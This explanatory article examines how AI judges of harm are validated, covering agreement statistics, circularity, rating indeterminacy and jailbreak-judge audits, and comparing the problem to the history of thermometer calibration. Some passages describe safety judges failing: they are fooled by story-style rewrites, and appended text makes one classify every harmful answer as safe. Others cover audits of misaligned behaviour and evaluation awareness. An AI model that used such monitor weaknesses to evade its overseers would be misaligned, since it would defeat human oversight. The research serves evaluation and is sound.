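# Can AI judges of harm be validated without an independent ground truth?

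## What an AI judge of harm does and what it is checked against

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to score or classify another model's output, a practice also called "LLM-as-a-judge". LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers and developers use AI judges mainly because human readers are slow and expensive, and a single safety test can produce thousands of conversations. Judges score many properties, including relevance, helpfulness and harm. A harm score is the verdict or number that an AI judge gives for how harmful or unsafe an output is.

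Checking whether a harm score is right requires a reference standard to compare it with. A bathroom scale can be checked against known weights. For an AI judge of harm, the reference standard is usually a set of labels from people, and sometimes the verdicts of a second language model. Neither is an independent measurement of harm in the way a known weight is independent of the scale.

### One answer, from question to score

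In an invented case, a 63-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has $40,000 in savings and will retire in two years. A friend has doubled his money in a single technology stock, and she asks whether to move her savings into it. The chatbot answers that the company has strong prospects, that two years leaves time for a good gain, and that she might keep a little cash aside. It does not mention that she could lose the money.

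An evaluator now sends the question and the answer to a judge model with a rubric (written scoring instructions). Under this rubric, the judge gives a score from 1 (no realistic risk to the user) to 5 (serious loss or injury is likely if the user follows the advice) and a one-line explanation. The judge returns a 4 and the explanation that the answer steers retirement savings into one stock without a warning. Because the score meets the threshold for harm (say, 3 or above), a program adds one to a tally. After a few thousand such exchanges, the evaluator publishes the percentage of answers counted as harmful, possibly without anyone having read a single exchange.

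The rubric, the threshold and the choice of judge model all affect that percentage. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, ran a real version of this process on questions about regulated advice, such as finance, and automated decisions about people. Their rubric had six yes/no questions, including whether the answer was safe and whether it gave any warnings. Reading one judge's verdicts by hand, they found that it often failed to flag a missing warning, for instance when an answer flatly predicted someone's credit score. In one case the judge marked the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe for lack of warnings but passed the English original, which also lacked them.

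### Where the scores go

Much of this happens in benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. Developers also rely on judges in their own safety reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model probes the model under study in a simulated scenario. A separate judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as cooperation with fraud and help with chemical weapons.

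The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. The absolute numbers therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic calls the scores "valuable primarily for comparing models". A judge that is too harsh by the same amount everywhere will still rank the models correctly, but one that is harsher on a particular model's style of writing will not. The judge here was an older Claude model, so its scores may reflect self-preference bias (a judge's tendency to overrate its own or its model family's outputs). Anthropic concluded from these scores that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the November report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge again scores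 audit transcripts from 1 to 10, this time for signs that the model treated the situation as a test.

Scores of this kind can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a fixed program or, as Anthropic notes, another language model. OpenAI says it improved its grading during reinforcement learning, among other things, to make its model GPT-6 Astra better aligned. When an AI judge supplies the grade, its mistakes distort what the next model learns as well as what is reported.

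### Checking a judge against people

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to validate a judge. The evaluators choose a sample of outputs, called the validation corpus. Several people rate each output, and so does the judge. The evaluators merge the human ratings of each output into a single verdict, the gold label, which they treat as correct. They then report how often the judge agrees with the gold labels, and if the rate is high, they let the judge score everything else alone.

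Raters' labels can be merged by vote or by average. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that take input from a user's camera, used the majority vote of three annotators on 225 question-answer pairs. Its judge matched that vote on 80.0% to 96.4% of the pairs, depending on the question. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared its judge with the mean of five people's ratings on seven-point scales, one of which measured perceived harm. Both methods remove the raters' disagreements from the gold label.

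Percentages like these are raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Raw agreement is easy to understand and, for harm, easy to misread, because in many samples almost every output is safe. Suppose that people and a judge both label 1,000 answers, with this result:

| | People: safe | People: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: safe | 949 | 25 | 974 |
| Judge: harmful | 25 | 1 | 26 |
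| Total | 974 | 26 | 1,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 950 of the 1,000 answers, a raw agreement of 95%. But the judge caught only one of the 26 answers that people called harmful. A program that labeled every answer "safe" would have agreed with people on 97.4% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It asks how much of the agreement goes beyond what two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "safe" and "harmful" but handed out the labels at random:

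κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the table, p_e is 0.974 × 0.974 + 0.026 × 0.026, or about 0.949. Kappa is then (0.950 − 0.949) / (1 − 0.949), or about 0.01 when calculated from the unrounded values. If half of the answers had been harmful and the 50 disagreements were still split evenly, raw agreement would still be 95%, but p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.9.

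Real data can look much like the invented table. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judge models label the same answers and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for more than two raters. The judges agreed 73.77% of the time on whether an English answer about regulated advice or automated decisions was safe, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. One judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict across six language versions of an answer 98.67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.09. The six judges agreed 91.95% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60, on prompts about violence and similar overt harms, where the labels were more mixed.

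Published validations do not always give enough weight to the correction for chance agreement. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of mental-health counselling dialogues, reports raw agreement of 77.9% to 86.8% between its judge and human experts, but a kappa of only 0.327 to 0.387. It calls this "strong alignment", although such a kappa is only "fair" on the conventional verbal scale it cites. The judge found over 90% of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful, so most of the disagreement seems to come from dialogues that the judge flagged and the experts did not.

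*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a small judge model with a constant judge that always gave the most common label. On 54 model answers labelled by the author, the judge model's rate of agreement with the author was mostly about the same as the constant judge's. The test favoured the judge model, because its instructions described the expected behaviour for each item.

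A low kappa is also ambiguous, because when one label dominates, kappa and alpha can fall close to zero even though the raters agree on almost every case. Both are undefined when every label is the same. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged the safety of its own answers and matched itself in 100% of cases across all six languages when the answers concerned regulated advice or automated decisions. The table has no alpha for that result, as one would expect if every answer got the same label. The result is little evidence for or against the judge, which had almost no chance to tell two kinds of answer apart in this sample.

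The obvious remedy is to put more harmful outputs into the sample, but the sample then no longer resembles ordinary traffic. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) added harmful outputs for its human check and found a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and one annotator on unsafe answers. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, selected items by the judge's verdicts and warns that raw agreement on them does not carry over to all outputs. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the sample.

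### Reliability, validity and circularity

A high kappa on a sensible sample could still reflect either reliability or validity. Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives the same result when what it measures has not changed. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. A judge that answers "safe" to everything is perfectly reliable, but it is not a valid measure of harm because it cannot distinguish harmful content from safe content. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which offers guiding questions for people who use AI judges, takes its definition of validity from the social sciences, where a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the concept they are supposed to assess.

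*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on pairs of texts in four domains. In some pairs, the edit changed only the style. In others, a minimal edit changed the relevant property, and human annotators decided the direction of the change. A good judge should keep its verdict in the first case and change it in the second. With all judges set to be about equally steady, they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts and 0.319 for changing them, so a developer who tested only whether verdicts stayed the same under rewording would have missed the second result.

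Validity can also fail because the judge was asked the wrong question, and a better judge won't fix that. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents working in teams that was meant to count the falsehoods an agent asserted. Its judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judge models reproduced the error when scored in the same way. Judges of harm could easily make a similar error. A rubric that flags any answer that "discusses dangerous doses" will flag a pharmacist's warning, and several judges may agree on the flag.

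Circularity means using an instrument, or something derived from it, to show that the same instrument is trustworthy. It comes in degrees. *Safety for Whom?* used human labels on 225 pairs to pick the threshold that turns its judge's score into a yes or no, and it also reports agreement on 225 pairs. If these are the same pairs, the agreement figure is slightly inflated, because the threshold was chosen to fit those labels. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* also used human ratings to build its judge, as worked examples in the judge's instructions, but it tested the judge on held-out items.

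*IndicSafeEval* (2026) tests models in Indian languages. Its annotators scored answers under the same safety policy and guidelines as the judge. Agreement was high, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 on the choice between safe and unsafe. This is decent evidence that the judge applies the policy as a person would, but not that the policy captures harm, because any gap in the policy affects both the person and the judge.

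*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) uses the word for a slower and larger process. On this account, once success on a benchmark counts as the capability, developers optimise for the benchmark, and the field's idea of the capability shrinks to what the benchmark can detect. Kalaitzidis separates this from Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking a fixed target once people aim at the measure. Here the target changes too. For harm, this would mean that "harmless" gradually came to mean "scores low with the usual judges", and by that definition the judges could hardly be wrong.

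### Three ways to lack a ground truth

When evaluators say that harm has no ground truth, they may mean quite different things, and the invented case can illustrate each.

The harm may be real but unobserved. Whether the woman follows the advice and loses money, and whether she would have bought the stock without it, are matters of fact, but the evaluator's record ends with the chatbot's answer. In an audit like Anthropic's, another model plays the user, so the harm in question is what would have happened to a real person.

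People may also reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. Say she buys the stock and it goes up. Some will call the answer harmful because it led her to risk money she could not afford to lose; others will say that an adult got the opinion she asked for. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating, and they argue that for many such items a gold label may not exist. The judges studied by Vishnubhotla and colleagues disagreed in a similar way. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the answers in regulated fields unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were much more lenient.

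The last possibility is that nobody has collected the labels yet. If the woman had asked in Marathi, competent readers might have agreed at once about the answer, but somebody would first have had to find and pay them, as *IndicSafeEval* did. Anthropic lists a similar gap among its audit's blind spots. Most sessions are in English, so the scores underweight misbehaviour that appears more readily in other languages.

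With enough money and time, researchers can collect the missing labels. They could also learn some of the unobserved outcomes by following up with real users, though this would be slow and raise privacy problems. Where people reasonably disagree, more labels will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't settle who is right.

In all three situations, evaluators are tempted to check judges against more judges. Coherence-based validation means checking instruments only against themselves and each other, with no outside reference standard. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did this deliberately. Without gold labels, they compared each judge with itself across translations and paraphrases, and with five other judges on the same answers. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* used a model from a second company to re-score 250 answers, to "bound judge error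 without a human anchor". The two judges agreed on 95.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.67 on unsafe answers.

That leaves 12 answers on which they differed. If each answer is either safe or unsafe, exactly one judge was wrong on each of the 12, so the two made at least 12 errors between them. But an answer that both misjudged counts as agreement, so the comparison sets no maximum on their errors. What can anyone learn by comparing judges only with themselves and with each other, and what further assumptions would it take to learn more?

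## Human labels and measured outcomes as a reference for harm

For many harms, there is a better reference than agreement between judges, though it takes more work to obtain. Evaluators who compare judges only with each other usually do so because they believe no such reference exists. People can read the outputs and label them without any help from the judge. Researchers can also measure what happens to people who use an AI system, and for fraud or bad medical advice that is closer to the harm than any label.

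### When more than one rating is reasonable

Most human labels come from a forced choice, in which the rater must pick exactly one option. Guerdan and colleagues' study, published as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compares this with asking raters to select every rating they consider reasonable. The difference matters when a rater can see a case for both "harmful" and "not harmful".

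Suppose ten people read the invented chatbot answer that steered a woman's retirement savings into a single stock. Four think that only "not harmful" is reasonable, two think that only "harmful" is, and four think a sensible person could say either. If the form allows only one choice and those last four give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, the vote is 8 to 2 for "not harmful", which becomes the gold label. If the form lets them tick both boxes, six of the ten tick "harmful" and eight tick "not harmful".

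Two judges now rate the same answer ten times with each form:

| | Forced choice: "harmful" | Tick all: "harmful" | Tick all: "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Judge A, ten runs | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Judge B, ten runs | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Judge A never ticks both boxes. Judge B rates the answer exactly as ambiguous as people do, but picks "harmful" when forced to choose in a doubtful case. On the forced-choice ratings, Judge A matches people perfectly and Judge B contradicts the gold label. If the developer wants to hold back any answer that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful, this one should be held back, because six in ten people ticked "harmful". With the tick-all form, Judge B holds it back and Judge A lets it through, so the usual validation against forced-choice ratings would have picked the wrong judge for this job.

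More forced-choice ratings would not have helped. If eight people choose "not harmful" and two choose "harmful", anywhere from two to all ten may consider "harmful" a reasonable answer, because the eight may all have been certain or all have been torn.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much the rating format matters, using nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks that covered properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They selected judges by their agreement with people, then measured how well the selected judges did practical jobs, such as filtering outputs or estimating how many had a given property. Judges selected on forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected on tick-all ratings.

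That figure is a maximum, and it rests partly on simulation. The datasets held only forced-choice ratings from people, so the researchers did not know how likely a rater who chose the negative option was to accept the positive one too. (In the invented example, this probability is four out of eight, or 0.5.) They tried a plausible range of values based on the judges' own, which ran from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. When the probability was low, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole spread of ratings instead of majority votes, did almost as well as the tick-all measure. The gap between them widened at around 0.2 to 0.3. How badly the problem affects harm scores therefore depends on how often people who rate harm would accept both options, which the experiment did not measure.

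The remedy takes fairly little work. Rating a subset of 100 items both ways was enough to recover most of the benefit, and a clearly defined "maybe" option can prevent part of the problem. Evaluators can therefore still use a human reference when people reasonably disagree, but it should often be the share of people who accept each label.

### An audit of safety judges with 6,642 human labels

Validation can also mislead when a judge agrees well with people on the validation sample but is then used on very different outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this problem in tests of jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The attacks, models and topics can all change between validation and use. Attacks can distort the text a model produces, each model has its own writing style, and some topics are harder to judge. For instance, subtle propaganda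 may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and tried five attack methods on four openly downloadable models. The simplest method was to repeat the plain request. People then labelled 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for the rest. In a check of 90 assignments, agreement on whether outputs were harmful was 95%.

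Four published safety judges then rated 2,746 of these outputs. People had labeled half of them harmful, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges' accuracy averaged in the mid-50s and varied with the model under attack. On responses to plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model.

A badly placed threshold does not explain this. AUROC, a standard measure that does not depend on any threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For one judge, JailJudge, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on the Llama model.

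"Coin flip" fairly describes the accuracy of safety judges on this sample, but not in general. People labelled only the outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This screening removed nearly all the easy cases, such as plain refusals. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals and 100 look suspicious. A judge that is right about every refusal and half of the suspicious outputs is 95% accurate overall, but 50% accurate in an audit of the suspicious ones. The screening could therefore explain much of the gap between the audit and the high agreement in earlier validations.

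In tests of attacks, though, the suspicious outputs matter most, because they decide whether an attack counts as a success. StrongREJECT did poorly on them. People rated 1,437 of its flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so almost four in five flags were false alarms. (The paper gives the percentages for these counts the wrong way round, but it also notes that outputs become rarer as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts.) The audit can't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it had passed.

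False alarms on this scale can reverse published comparisons of attacks. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Evaluators commonly count a success as soon as the judge flags any one output, and one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts would produce about ten false flags, and a request that the model had refused every time would count as a success. When the researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed, the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison became the weakest.

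This correction is crude because it ignores missed harms and treats ten flags on a request the same as one. If one flag in five is genuine and the errors are independent, ten flags on the same request give an 89% chance that at least one is genuine. This is why the researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request. But the errors are probably not independent, since whatever causes a judge to wrongly flag one output may well cause it to wrongly flag others for the same request.

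The human labels also showed that the judges shared errors. On several requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labelers. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge's accuracy was much lower than usual. Someone with only the judges' verdicts would have counted many of these cases as the most trustworthy, because the judges agreed.

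The researchers propose a benchmark limited to the 41 requests that the judges handled best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is automatic, because they chose the requests by the judges' accuracy on the same human labels. The benchmark also drops the kinds of harm that the judges assess least accurately, and a developer has no reason to think those are the least important.

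### The same content in a different style

The audit changed several things at once, whereas in *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the answers. They took 100 model answers that people had already labelled, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, as a news report and as a story. New human labels matched the old ones for 99% to 100% of the rewritten answers, so the rewriting had hardly changed whether people judged them harmful.

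Making the answers read like a story changed some judges' verdicts. HarmBench's judge missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% in the story style. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 instead became slightly more cautious, with false alarms up from 12% to 18%. Bullet lists made almost no difference. There were only 50 harmful answers, so the change for WildGuard comes from five answers and the change for HarmBench's judge from 12. The smaller differences could easily be noise.

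WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, at 93%. In a second test, the researchers added text to the answers but left the harmful content in place. With two of the three kinds of added text, WildGuard classified all 50 harmful answers as safe. Its accuracy on the original sample did not predict this failure. A judge can agree with people on one set of outputs by relying on features, such as tone, that correlate with harm in that set but not in another.

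These results support the advice of Bavaresco (2025) to validate a judge against human annotations for the specific task before using it. The task needs to be defined narrowly, because a new attack or a change of style made some of the judges in the two studies less reliable, even though they were being used to detect harmful outputs, as intended.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Having people label fresh outputs for every new model, attack and topic would require much of the work the judge was supposed to save. One compromise is to let the judge score everything, have people label a small random sample, and use those labels to correct the judge's estimate. Suppose the judge flags 10% of 10,000 answers as harmful. On another 200 answers, people find 14% harmful and the judge finds 11%. Adding the three-point difference to the judge's 10% gives a corrected estimate of 13%.

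Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With s for the human verdict on an answer (1 or 0) and s̃ for the judge's, the estimate is

θ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

The first sum runs over the N answers that only the judge has scored, and the second over the n answers that people have also labelled. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many random samples, however bad the judge is. But the second term has its own random error, which only more human labels will shrink.

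How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. With the best weighting and an unlimited supply of judge scores, n human labels are worth as much as n / (1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it scores can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit holds for every unbiased method of correction.

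Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and marks a model's answer wrong whenever it differs from the judge's own answer. If the model answers 90% correctly, the judge is wrong more often than the model when they disagree, so most of the answers it marks wrong are right. Such a judge cannot replace many human labels.

In a safety test, an answer's score is whether it is safe, so the same ceiling applies to a useful judge that agrees with people no more often than the model answers safely. Because harm is usually rare, even a judge much more capable than the model can be subject to this ceiling. Suppose 26 of 1,000 answers are harmful, as in the earlier example of raw agreement, but the judge now catches 20 of them and wrongly flags 20 safe answers. It agrees with people on 97.4% of the answers, which equals the share of safe answers. Here ρ² is about 0.37, and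 500 human labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate about as precise as roughly 790 human labels alone. That is a useful saving, but the judge in the earlier example, which caught only one of the 26, would save almost no labels.

In experiments on exam questions and open-ended conversations, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than a factor of two, and only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used.

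Leaving out the correction can put models in the wrong order even when the judge's agreement with people is high. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of the answers from each of two models, and that 96% of Model X's answers are safe, compared with 92% of Model Y's. If all the judge's errors on X are safe answers marked harmful, X scores 91%. If all its errors on Y are harmful answers marked safe, Y scores 97% and ranks above X despite being less safe. In general, an agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is ten percentage points here. Leading models often differ by much less. The judge's errors won't usually be this lopsided, but the agreement rate alone doesn't rule it out.

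*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach, building the judge's error rates into the estimate, with an extension for judges that perform unevenly on different kinds of output. This requires trustworthy information about the error rates, and the audit of safety judges suggests that rates measured on one attack or model may be wrong for another.

### Measuring what happens to people

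Another limit of human labels is that they record what a reader thinks of a text, and collecting more labels will not change that. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers scored a model's willingness to comply and not whether its instructions would work, so computer code that would never run could still count as harmful. That rule is sensible for testing whether a model refuses, but the resulting labels are weak evidence of whether anyone would come to harm.

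AI developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Models do very well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured something closer to the consequences by testing whether access to models made novices more successful in a real laboratory.

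The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks that represented the relevant skills. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers registered the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks, in advance so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

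Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with any effect from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

The interval is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that the models had no effect.

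Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in this group than in the other reached the step. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models improved results on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than the registered comparison.

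Hong and colleagues conclude that written benchmarks may overstate how much models help novices in a laboratory. One explanation they offer is that benchmark questions use an expert's vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The other is that participants may not have used the models effectively. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, and on the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more were no more successful. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model.

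The result is also a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do for a novice, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and people have had more practice with them. The trial left out parts of the real process, such as obtaining materials, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. It is still one of the best available examples of how to get a reference standard that no language model and no reader's opinion has shaped.

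The trial compared two groups of people and did not validate an AI judge, but it shows how far a harm score could be from the outcome that matters. A judge reading the participants' conversations might reasonably have flagged many as dangerous technical help. The risk depends on how much that help adds to what the same person would have managed with a search engine, which a judge cannot determine from a transcript. A control group supplies that comparison. To validate a judge this way, researchers could have it score the conversations and check whether higher scores go with more progress in the laboratory. Because there were nine successes in total on the core tasks, they would have to measure progress by the intermediate steps.

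A single outcome is of little use for judging advice. If the woman in the invented example follows the chatbot's advice and the stock happens to rise, that doesn't make the advice any better. Outcomes become informative when they are averaged over many people, ideally with random assignment, and rare harms require large samples. If 1% of people suffer a harm without an AI system, a trial needs roughly 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the system doubles the rate.

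### Which harms have an outcome to measure

Fraud and wrong medical advice are good candidates for checking AI judges against measured outcomes. Banks and victims can record the money lost to a scam, and a later diagnosis can show whether a chatbot was wrong to tell someone to stay at home. Researchers can't ethically expose people to real fraud or dangerous advice, so experiments have to use simulated scams, actors or written cases. These experiments assume that people behave in the simulation as they would in real life. Records of real losses avoid this assumption but usually lack a control group.

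For offence and cultural insensitivity, the situation is different:

| Harm | What researchers could measure | What still needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | Money lost, compared with a control group | Little, once the loss is established |
| Wrong medical advice | Delayed treatment, injury | How to weigh harm to a few against help to many |
| Dangerous technical help | Success at stand-in tasks, with and without AI | How much extra risk is acceptable |
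| Offensive content | How many people feel offended, and how strongly | Whose offence counts, and when it outweighs free expression |
| Cultural insensitivity | How members of the culture react | Who speaks for the culture when its members disagree |

Researchers can measure offence quite precisely by asking people, but this doesn't establish whether a joke that upsets 5% of readers is harmful. Many people's answer would depend on whether those readers belong mostly to the group the joke is about or are scattered across the population. The reference standard therefore depends on whom researchers ask and how they combine the answers.

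People's reactions are a large part of harms such as offense, so human ratings measure much of the harm directly. Reducing those ratings to a single gold label would discard the most useful information, which is how many people object and who they are. Without a single label, a judge can still be tested on how well it predicts each group's reactions. The developer or a regulator should decide whether an output that offends some groups and not others counts as harmful, and write that decision into the rubric before the judge scores anything.

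## Thermometers compared with other thermometers

Physicists had to choose between thermometers before they had any independent way of knowing the temperature. An evaluator with several AI judges and no reference standard for harm is in a similar position. The history is useful because the physicists made progress, and because it is fairly clear which parts of that progress came from comparing instruments. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, traces this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

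### The circle

A liquid thermometer measures the volume of its liquid. Its maker marks the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between the marks into 100 equal steps. The steps match equal rises in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly. To check this, the maker would have to heat the liquid by exactly ten degrees at several points on the scale, which requires a thermometer that already works.

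Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" refers to the law connecting what people can observe with what they want to know. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, explains the problem in four steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, in this case temperature. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, in this case volume. The inference relies on a law, X = f(Y). But they cannot test the law without knowing X as well as Y.

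The choice of liquid makes a large difference, as Chang's figures for three thermometers show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers set them to. Between those points, nothing in the table shows which column is most accurate. Similarly, two AI judges may both pass a polite refusal and both flag instructions for a bomb, yet differ on most cases in between.

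One way to avoid this circularity is to define temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads, but then the mercury thermometer cannot be wrong. An evaluator who defines harm as a high score from a particular judge also avoids the circularity, but can no longer count any of that judge's scores as wrong.

### De Luc's mixtures

Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, tried to produce known temperatures without relying on a thermometer. Mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees in an insulated vessel should give water at 50 degrees, and mixing three parts boiling water with one part freezing water should give 75. De Luc could then see which thermometer came closest to the calculated values.

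In the results De Luc published in 1772, mercury came closest to the calculated temperature. On a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 at a calculated 40 degrees, while olive oil read 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

The calculation assumes that water's specific heat is constant, meaning that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. Suppose that water needed 10% more heat per degree above 50°C than below. Boiling water would then hold 105 units of heat above freezing instead of 100 (50 for the lower half of the range and 55 for the upper). Mixing it with the same amount of freezing water would leave each half with 52.5 units, and the mixture would be at about 52.3°C. De Luc's method would then have shown an error of more than two degrees in a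 perfect thermometer, larger than the error it showed for mercury.

Measuring the specific heat of water at different temperatures takes a thermometer, so the circle returns. Nor could theory settle the matter. Physicists of the time often treated heat as a fluid called caloric, but they disagreed about how it behaved. According to the NYU notes, John Dalton's version implied that De Luc's mixtures were hotter than calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. Dalton objected that mixing hot and cold water was of little use until someone had settled the point. (Modern measurements put the variation at about 1% between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was quite good. He just had no way to show it.)

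An evaluator could make a similar mistake by splicing one harmful sentence into nine harmless ones and calling the result "10% harmful". One sentence in ten is harmful, but that isn't evidence that a passage's harm is proportional to its share of harmful sentences.

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest goal than finding out which thermometer was true. He asked which types of thermometer had what he called comparability, meaning that all instruments of one type gave the same reading in the same circumstances, even if they differed in construction.

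Comparability depends on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath read 250 and 253, an experimenter can know that at least one is wrong without knowing which.

Mercury thermometers failed the test. The glass expands along with the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with four kinds of glass, all of which agreed at 0 and 100:

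| Air thermometer | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

At 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Disagreement between mercury thermometers is enough to reject them, so the air thermometer in the top row is there only for comparison.

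Air thermometers agreed with one another much more closely. They measure temperature by the pressure or volume of trapped air, so Regnault varied how much air they held. In one comparison, the air in the second thermometer was about a quarter less dense than in the first, yet their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees between roughly 95 and 340 degrees. Regnault adopted the air thermometer for all temperatures above 100 degrees.

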